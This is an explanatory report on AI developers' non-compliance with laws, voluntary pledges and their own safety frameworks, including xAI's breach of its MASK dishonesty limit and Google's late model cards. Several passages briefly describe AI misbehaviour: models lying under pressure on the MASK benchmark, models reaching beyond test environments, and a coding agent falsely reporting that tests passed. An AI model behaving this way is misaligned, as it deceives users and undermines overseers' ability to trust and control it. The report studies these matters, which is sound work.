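# What counts as non-compliance by AI developers: legal duties, voluntary commitments and confidential policies

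## What it means for an AI developer to fail to comply

Non-compliance, or a compliance failure, is an AI developer's failure to do what a rule that applies to it requires. The developers concerned, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define these models by the computing power used to train them. Most rules on how these companies handle severe risks began as documents the companies wrote themselves. These are usually safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and which safeguards each level of risk triggers. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and most risk management remains voluntary, though a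 few jurisdictions have started to write parts of it into law.

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its policy not to release any model able to help with serious cyberattacks until an outside firm has tested the filters that block such requests. In March it releases such a model without the test. The firm starts testing in May and finds nothing alarming, and nobody is harmed in the meantime.

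The consequences of the same release depend on where the developer made the promise. If a statute requires the developer to follow its published framework, and the promise is in that framework, the developer broke the law in March. The good result in May might reduce the penalty, but it does not undo the breach. If the promise appeared only in a public pledge, the developer broke its word and critics can say so, but no authority can fine it for that alone. If the promise appeared only in an internal manual, managers might reprimand someone, waive the rule or delete it, and outsiders would probably never learn that it existed.

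This section covers only companies that break rules, which is a separate issue from models that disobey their instructions.

### Where the rules come from

Rules for AI developers come from four sources: AI-specific statutes, general law, voluntary commitments and confidential policies.

An AI-specific statute creates a legal duty, meaning a requirement that a public authority or a court can enforce. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one for frontier models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The main example abroad is the European Union's AI Act. The American laws draw heavily on what companies had already written. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to publish a safety framework and then follow it, but leave the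 substance to the developer, Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The developer therefore decides most of what its legal duty requires. One political reason is that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed, as the think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026.

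General law applies to every business, including AI developers. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden in phone calls to discourage people from voting in a New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission relied on telephone law that predates voice cloning. The consultant faced a $6 million fine, and the company that transmitted the calls faced a $1 million fine. Neither had built the AI, so the case is only indirect evidence of how far older law applies to developers.

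Several branches of general law could apply. Consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead their customers. It can support a deception claim, which alleges that a company misled the public, for example by saying it followed a policy when it did not. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safe roads or clean water. American states have sued opioid makers under it, with mixed results. Contract law lets whoever bargained for a promise enforce it. If a hospital's purchase agreement includes the outside test from the invented case, the hospital can sue over the missing test, but a stranger generally cannot.

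Less obviously, voluntary promises can also support a claim of negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that once a safety practice has become common in the industry and experts endorse it, a plaintiff can cite it against a company that skipped it, even if the practice began as a pledge. But a negligence claim requires an injury. There was none in the invented case, so the claim would fail whatever the company had promised.

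A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain safety frameworks and adhere to them. Wildeford thinks companies have some incentive to keep such promises, because breaking them risks public anger and then legislation, but only as long as somebody is watching. A company can also usually withdraw a voluntary commitment. Google announced in 2018, after employees protested against a military project, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have had merit.

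A confidential policy is an internal rule, or part of a published one, that outsiders cannot read. Managers enforce it on employees. A regulator usually learns of it through a subpoena, a lawsuit or an employee who discloses it.

Rules also move between these sources. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the foundation for federal aviation regulation. Wildeford expects AI pledges to follow a similar path, if there is time. A rule can also belong to two sources at once. If a company copies a line from its manual into a framework that a statute requires it to follow, the line is both a private rule and a legal duty, and waiving the private rule does not remove the legal duty.

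### Six parts of a definition

A definition of non-compliance has to specify whose rule applies, whom it binds, what conduct breaks it, what state of mind a breach requires, who decides whether a breach has occurred, and what consequences follow.

Whose rule it is matters mainly because the owner can change it. A developer can rewrite its own manual whenever it wants, but it cannot rewrite a statute. The state frontier laws fall awkwardly in between because they impose a statutory duty to follow a framework that the company itself writes and can revise.

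Whether a rule binds a developer can depend on a threshold. A pledge binds the companies that signed it, while a statute that defines frontier models by training compute binds developers above a set amount. A developer just below that amount could do everything in the invented case without breaking the statute, even if its model were just as good at hacking.

What counts as breaking a rule is often less clear than its drafters hoped. For example, if a company promises to test a model before "release", the promise might cover both giving the model to two hundred trusted customers and using it only internally, or it might cover neither.

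A developer's state of mind makes a large difference to whether it is judged non-compliant, though this gets little attention in public debate. Suppose the March release went ahead for one of three reasons: an engineer forgot to book the test, the chief executive knew about the promise and went ahead anyway, or the company's lawyers sincerely read the promise as not applying. Under a strict rule, all three are breaches. If the rule punishes only knowing violations, the chief executive's decision is clearly a breach and the engineer's slip probably isn't. General law also varies. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive statement without proving that the company meant to deceive, whereas a private plaintiff who alleges fraud normally has to prove knowledge or recklessness.

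The company, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court could decide whether a developer has complied. For most safety frameworks, the company decides first, and often no one else does. Gallagher mainly objects that developers judge their own compliance with rules they wrote, and that no independent body exists to settle disputes about what a framework means before the model is released. A court may eventually rule, but by then the model has been on the market for months or years.

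A developer that fails to comply may face a fine, an order to change its conduct, damages, bad press or nothing. Whether it broke a rule is a separate question from what the consequences are, though people often judge whether a rule is real by its consequences. A company can plainly violate a rule that carries no penalty, and it can pay a settlement without anyone having established that it violated anything.

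### Five kinds of failure

Companies fall short of their rules in different ways, which the law treats very differently. The examples below are invented, and each is a variation on the same promise of an outside test.

- Open breach: the developer releases the model with no test and offers no theory of why the promise did not apply.
- Avoidance by interpretation: the developer calls its new model an "update" and decides that the promise covered only "new models".
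- Weakening the rule before it binds: a week before the release, the developer changes "will test" to "may test".
- A false statement about compliance: the developer tells customers that the outside firm has finished a test which it has not begun.
- Failure to disclose: the test uncovers a serious flaw, and the developer leaves it out of a report that the law requires.

Gallagher sorts real cases from 2025 and 2026 under ignoring, evading and changing the rules, which correspond to open breach, avoidance by interpretation and weakening. False statements and failures to disclose should be separate categories because they concern what a company tells people, and the law may apply to that even when the underlying promise was voluntary. A developer that breaks a pledge and admits it may have violated nothing enforceable, but falsely advertising that it kept the pledge gives a consumer protection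 agency possible grounds for action.

It is hard for outsiders to tell when a developer has interpreted a rule in order to avoid it. Rules about new technology are ambiguous, and a good-faith reading can look just like a search for a loophole. Timing is some evidence, since an interpretation that the developer published before it knew the model's test results deserves more trust than one that first appears in the release announcement.

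On most definitions, a company that weakens a rule and then follows the new version has not failed to comply. Gallagher regards this as a failure that current laws cannot address, which seems right for laws that require companies to follow their frameworks but set few minimum standards for what the frameworks contain. There are reasons not to treat every such change as non-compliance. A company that could never loosen a promise would have good reason to promise very little, and some early safeguards will turn out to be useless. A rule on how companies may amend their frameworks, requiring notice and published reasons for example, would catch a company that quietly weakened its framework a week before a release, while still letting companies revise their early commitments.

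### The law in the United States in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The frontier AI laws in force or on their way are state laws, and federal politicians have been trying to override them for more than a year. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid act of Congress displaces conflicting state law.

In a renewed attempt in November 2025, Republican lawmakers circulated language to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump warned states against regulating AI at about the same time, but six months later they were increasingly doing so anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

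In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework under which Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states would lose the power to regulate AI development. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep their laws of general applicability, including those against fraud and those protecting consumers. Gallagher points out that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace the preempted state rules. Under such a law, a state could probably no longer penalise the developer in the invented case for skipping its promised test, but it could still sue if the developer had lied to customers about the test.

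Members of the House have tried to pair preemption of state laws with federal duties. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which included requirements for frontier models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development, but not on AI use, for three years. On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of the same framework, and announced it in Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan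 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, and that its sponsors want those standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The audits would be the biggest change for compliance, because someone outside the company would check whether it complied.

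Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, so a developer could breach it while keeping every promise in its own framework. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

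Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate majority, has proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan from day one (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). His letter said Democrats would likely hold no more than 56 seats. The new majority cannot legislate alone, because ending a filibuster normally takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push any bill toward light regulation. The FRONTIER Act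 lapses unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027.

The privacy group EPIC, which opposes preemption, argues that no president or agency can override state AI laws without Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still publicly debating a federal override at the start of December, while states led on regulation.

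## Pledges to the White House, from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would build and release their models. Eight more joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. What counts as breaking a commitment depends on its wording.

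### What the companies promised

The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. On safety, the companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and governments. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The four commitments on trust were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what each model can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

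Some of these pledges are specific enough that a breach would be easy to identify. A company that lets every employee download its unreleased weights has clearly broken the promise to limit access to people whose job requires it. Other pledges are so loose that a company would break them only if it did almost nothing. For example, the companies "commit generally" to protecting children, and it is hard to imagine a large technology company with no child protection measures.

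The promise on AI-generated content covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermark or other marking system, and it sets no deadline for developing one. A company that never does so is arguably breaking the promise, but there is no identifiable date on which the breach occurs.

### Two clauses that limit the promises

Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". Suppose a developer releases its flagship in April and a cheaper model in October. The cheaper model is weaker overall but better at finding security holes, and the developer releases it without any red-teaming. This doesn't break the developer's commitments, because the October model is out of scope.

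"Overall more powerful" has no definition either. Models are often better at some tasks and worse at others, and the company making the promise also makes the comparison. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the day of signing or the day of release. If it means the day of signing, the pledge covers nearly every flagship since 2023, but if it means the day of release, the pledge doesn't require red-teaming or a report for a new model that merely matches the company's last one.

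*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July version as covering models more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Under that wording, a company that trailed its rivals could release the best model it had ever built without the commitments applying to it. The September wording covered such models.

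The red-teaming and reporting promises also apply only to major or significant public releases, so a company could use a far more capable model internally for a year without triggering either.

Under the other limiting clause, the companies "intend" the commitments to last only until regulation on "substantially the same issues" takes effect. The White House text leaves open whether a state or foreign law would count, and whether the commitments lapse together or one by one. A company might argue that California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, ended its promise to report on safety tests. It would have a harder time arguing that the same law, which is about safety frameworks, ended its promise to support work on cancer detection. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

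No one has the job of deciding such disputes. Wang and colleagues think the main design flaw of the 2023 commitments is that the government created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them or for telling the public.

### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues did the judging themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For the commitment on societal risks, for example, they judged separately whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. With 16 companies, that made 480 judgements.

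For each indicator, a company gets a 1 if its own public documents are enough to show that it did what the indicator describes, and a 0 if the documents fall short or the search found nothing. The researchers first collected model cards, policies, technical reports and blog posts by hand. They then ran a scripted search through Perplexity, an AI search service, for every pair of company and indicator, and checked the pages it returned. They ignored leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship on that date.

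The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points, one of which every company received for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety. But Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off, while the others had all signed at least fifteen months before it.

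The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September 2023 signers 44.6%. Two extra months probably do not explain so large a gap, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to meeting the commitments. Six of the seven July signers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Those six took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored 36.7%, level with the weakest of the September group. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, though the evidence comes from only one company.

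Part of the forum members' lead comes from the rubric itself. The researchers gave all six members the point for sharing information with other companies and the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because of their forum membership. Together the two are worth 6.7 percentage points.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The paper gives their average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, a difference due entirely to Palantir. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for this commitment, while the score tables give it all three. The overall average of 53.3% includes those three points and would be 52.7% without them. Ten other companies scored zero on weights: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points out of three,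 and Amazon and Google got one.

### What a low score means

The scores do not show that ten companies broke their promise to protect their weights, because the companies never promised to publish how they would do so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might keep quiet about its security because it takes security seriously. Anthropic lost a point here because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically stating that they restrict access to model weights. Its actual security may or may not have the same gap.

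An illustrative example, with invented companies and numbers, shows how far silence can move a score.

| Invented company | Indicators it really satisfies | Of those, indicators it documents in public | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 of 30 | 15 | 50% |
| B | 15 of 30 | 15 | 50% |
| C | 18 of 30 | 18 | 60% |

Company A does nearly everything it promised but gets the same score as Company B, which does half, because twelve of the indicators A satisfies are undocumented. Company C scores ten points higher than A while satisfying nine fewer indicators. Each undocumented indicator lowers a company's overall score by 3.3 points, but lowers its score for the relevant commitment by much more. If the three indicators on model weights are among A's twelve undocumented ones, A scores 0% on that commitment despite keeping it in full.

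The score can also overstate what a company has done, so it isn't a reliable minimum, even if the company has done everything it documented. Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so the researchers gave it all four points for marking such content by default. Without those four indicators, Anthropic has 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. Only half the companies make such models, which helps explain why the commitment to mark this content had the highest average score, at 92.2%.

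The researchers also gave a company credit for good steps even when its other actions worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Almost all the evidence is what companies chose to write about themselves.

The total also depends on weighting. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much. If the eight commitments count equally, the average falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

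The two researchers who scored each pair independently agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous, because companies earned about half the points and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The four authors settled the other 117 cases by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to differences in how they apply to each company. If two careful readers with the same documents disagree this often, a company accused of breaking one of these promises will usually have a reasonable defence.

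Some companies had already made such a defence. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required it to share more than it had made public. Meta earned three of the four points on information sharing, but not for the published material. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who report security flaws, but it had not specified that these covered its AI systems, and it lost the point. The researchers' readings seem sensible, but they are interpretations, and nobody gave the researchers authority to impose them on the companies.

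The rubric is most reliable where companies promised to publish something, such as reports on their new models, because a missing report is itself evidence of a failure. OpenAI came first overall but lost points for not reporting its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses. Amazon described how it had red-teamed its Nova models but did not publish the results, which the White House text requires. Whether that requirement applies to Nova depends on the version of the commitments. The September wording covers Nova if it was more powerful than Amazon's own earlier models, while the July wording, which Amazon originally signed, covers it only if it was more powerful than the whole industry's earlier models.

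The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. Every company reported its model's capabilities, for example, but companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public follow-up, such as a report six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its actions on each commitment, though the page gives only Anthropic's own view of its compliance.

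### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The accord is not a regulation, so it does not trigger the clause that ends those commitments, and those five companies are formally under both.

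The accord runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
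- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The 2023 pledge mostly covered what companies would do, and outsiders had to guess whether they had done it. The accord deals with who checks that companies comply. An outside auditor could see the unpublished security practices that scored zero under Wang and colleagues' rubric. However, the auditor reports to the company's board, and the published accounts of the accord do not mention any duty to publish the findings, so the public might not learn whether a company passed or failed.

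The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, Mascellino reports. Until the companies set those standards, the auditors may have no common basis for their audits.

Some failures would still be easy to identify. A company that never hires an outside auditor has not done what the accord calls for, however its wording is interpreted. It is much harder to judge whether the auditor is independent enough or the controls are good enough.

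Accounts of the accord mention no definition of non-compliance and no penalty for it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets this as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The text does allow that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. An overseer could put political pressure on a company that ignored the accord. A company that falsely told the public it was following the accord might face a deception claim, but only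 under general law.

Under one provision of the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. By the time of the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If the provision is a guarantee, another such incident would be a breach, however careful the company had been. If it only requires companies to have controls and fix the problems they find, the same incident might show that process working as intended. Mascellino describes nothing in the accord that would settle which reading is right.

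### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and states that the call remains open to new signatures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists, and Google, Meta and xAI are on neither. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so this commitment requires nothing where no such standards exist. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use,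 which the 2023 promises about releases did not cover. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text contains no deadlines or penalties, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

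## xAI and Google under their own published policies

The pledges to the White House mostly listed activities that companies would carry out. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each company would instead write down its own limits on risk and keep to them. xAI and Google both signed the commitments, and critics have since accused both of violating them.

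### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

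The commitments left almost everything else to the companies. Each company chose how to measure risk and where to set its thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and then judged whether its own model was below them. Two conditions help outsiders. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company that changes its approach has to publish its reasons. But the commitments appoint nobody to settle disputes and set no penalty for breaking them.

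A company most plainly breaks its voluntary commitments by publishing no safety framework at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six companies that had promised a framework and not delivered one, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, did publish something in time for the French summit. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, lists several benchmarks, or standard tests, for dangerous knowledge. In place of a threshold for each it has "X%" and an example, such as 15% on a virology test, and it leaves the real figures to a future version. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development", according to the news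 article *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, so it covered nothing that people were using.

Whether xAI met the deadline depends on whether its incomplete draft counts as a safety framework. The Seoul text requires thresholds, so the draft does not seem to qualify. Gallagher counts the fuller version from August 2025 as xAI's framework, which makes xAI six months late.

In July, between the two versions, xAI released its flagship Grok 4 without a model card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to keep a promise to share test results, but that is less clear-cut, at least under the August policy, in which xAI wrote only that it "may publish" such results. A model card for Grok 4 appeared in August.

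### The limit on dishonesty

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical criteria for deploying a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To address the risk of losing control of a model, xAI also required "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests whether a model will assert something it does not believe. A tester asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asks about the same subject in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In a hypothetical example, the model first says that a certain drug damages the liver. The tester then tells it to act as the manufacturer's press officer and asks about side effects. If the model now denies the damage, it has lied. The same denial would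 be a mistake rather than a lie if the model had believed all along that the drug was harmless. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* presents the test, with 1,000 public scenarios and results for 30 models.

xAI calculates the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. This is a fairly lenient measure. Suppose a model has no settled belief on 30 questions out of 100, lies on 40, and tells the truth or dodges on the other 30. Its dishonesty rate is 40%, so it passes, although it lied on more than half of the questions where it had a belief to contradict.

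Six days after xAI adopted the limit, it reported a rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1, a new model that writes software as an agent, reading and editing files and running code. xAI released the model despite this rate. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the rate was higher than Grok 4's and suggests that safety training may be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every request that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited.

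### The defence that it was a coding model

Gallagher summarises xAI's justification as a claim that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In the card, xAI made the narrower claim that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. The card does not mention the limit.

The policy's wording gives xAI little defence. It covers the development, deployment and release of "AI models such as Grok", and its limit for "system deployment" has no exception for coding models. The card weakens the defence further, because in it xAI concedes that customers can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, and gives this as the reason for running nearly all of the tests it had run on Grok 4. xAI also cannot argue that the score came from an earlier or less protected version, because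 it tested the final release version for honesty, with the same safety instructions that it inserts for customers.

xAI could have relied on a clause near the end of the policy. There xAI calls it "conceivable" that "for a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits of deploying a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A coding model might be such a type of release. But the card contains no comparison of benefits and risks. It argues that the risk is low, which is a different claim. The clause is also so broad that if xAI could invoke it silently, after seeing a bad score, the limit would hardly restrict anything. On the most natural reading, xAI broke its own policy.

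It is much less certain whether that made anyone less safe. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with agents. This seems right about honesty in general, since a coding agent that falsely reports that its tests passed can do damage before anyone checks. However, MASK measures lying under pressure in conversation, and xAI ran it without the software that lets the model act as an agent, so the score may not predict how the model behaves with that software. The rule xAI broke protected nobody if Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, is right in its *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the benchmark has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk".

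Stein-Perlman also pointed out the breach. xAI had not replied to him a week after he first published his criticism. The Information reported the story the week California's governor signed SB 53, and quoted his complaint that xAI was violating the policy and "trying to do so quietly". The complaint is a little harsh, since xAI itself published the score, but a customer who read only the card would not have learned that the policy set a limit.

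### What happened to the limit

Later models came out much closer to the line.

| Model and setting | Reported dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page on which Microsoft recommends turning reasoning on to reduce dishonesty. The policy does not specify whether a model passes when only one of its settings does. The 49% figure for Grok 4.1 Thinking is its dishonesty rate, which Gallagher mistakenly gives as an honesty rate. That result is also too close to the threshold to show whether the model passes. If xAI used the 1,000 public scenarios, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. The policy has no rule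 on margins or repeated runs.

On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new framework to comply with the law. It kept both the MASK limit and the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark. From January, xAI had a legal duty to follow this framework. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows that by April xAI was measuring dishonesty on "a modified version of the MASK dataset". It is unclear whether a limit on MASK still applies once the developer has altered the test.

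xAI (2026) dropped the 50% limit in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The new version makes a firmer promise, that xAI "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but it does not put the acceptance criteria into numbers. Outsiders could check a score of 71.9% against the old limit, but they cannot check whether xAI found a risk acceptable. The framework does not explain the change, although xAI promised at Seoul to explain such changes publicly and there may be good reasons to abandon a benchmark that critics thought irrelevant.

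### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google's first disputed release was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model yet and launched in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of promises that this appeared to break. The first was the reporting pledge Google made to the White House in 2023. Google accepted the second, a G7 code of conduct, later that year. It calls for public reporting on what advanced systems can and cannot do. The third came from the AI summit in Seoul, where Google made similar promises.

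Google could not easily have argued that the model was too weak for the White House pledge to apply, because it marketed the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Google first told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, it still had not published a model card. It did eventually publish the documentation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, refers readers to a technical report on the whole 2.5 series.

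None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a date for publication, so Google could say that it published late without breaking its promise. That reading is possible, but it makes the promise nearly useless, because a company could wait to report on a model until its successor was ready. People need the information when they decide whether to use the model. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research system weeks after release, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin.

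Google also declined to say whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risk. Nolan and Kahn consider Google's silence a potential violation. The promise allowed Google to answer that no outsider was involved, but did not clearly allow it to give no answer. However, the promise does not require companies to answer reporters' questions, and Google could have kept it by including the explanation in the later report.

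Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that if companies kept falling short of such promises, lawmakers would have to impose transparency requirements that they "can't shirk". The United States had no such requirement at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 all came out too early for SB 53 to apply to them. Google's next disputed release came six weeks after that law took effect.

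### Deep Think: a new model or an old one

Deep Think is a setting in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer before they answer. On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version, which Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls a "major upgrade". It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new safety results with it.

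Google re-evaluates a model under its Frontier Safety Framework when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model, published in November, still applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

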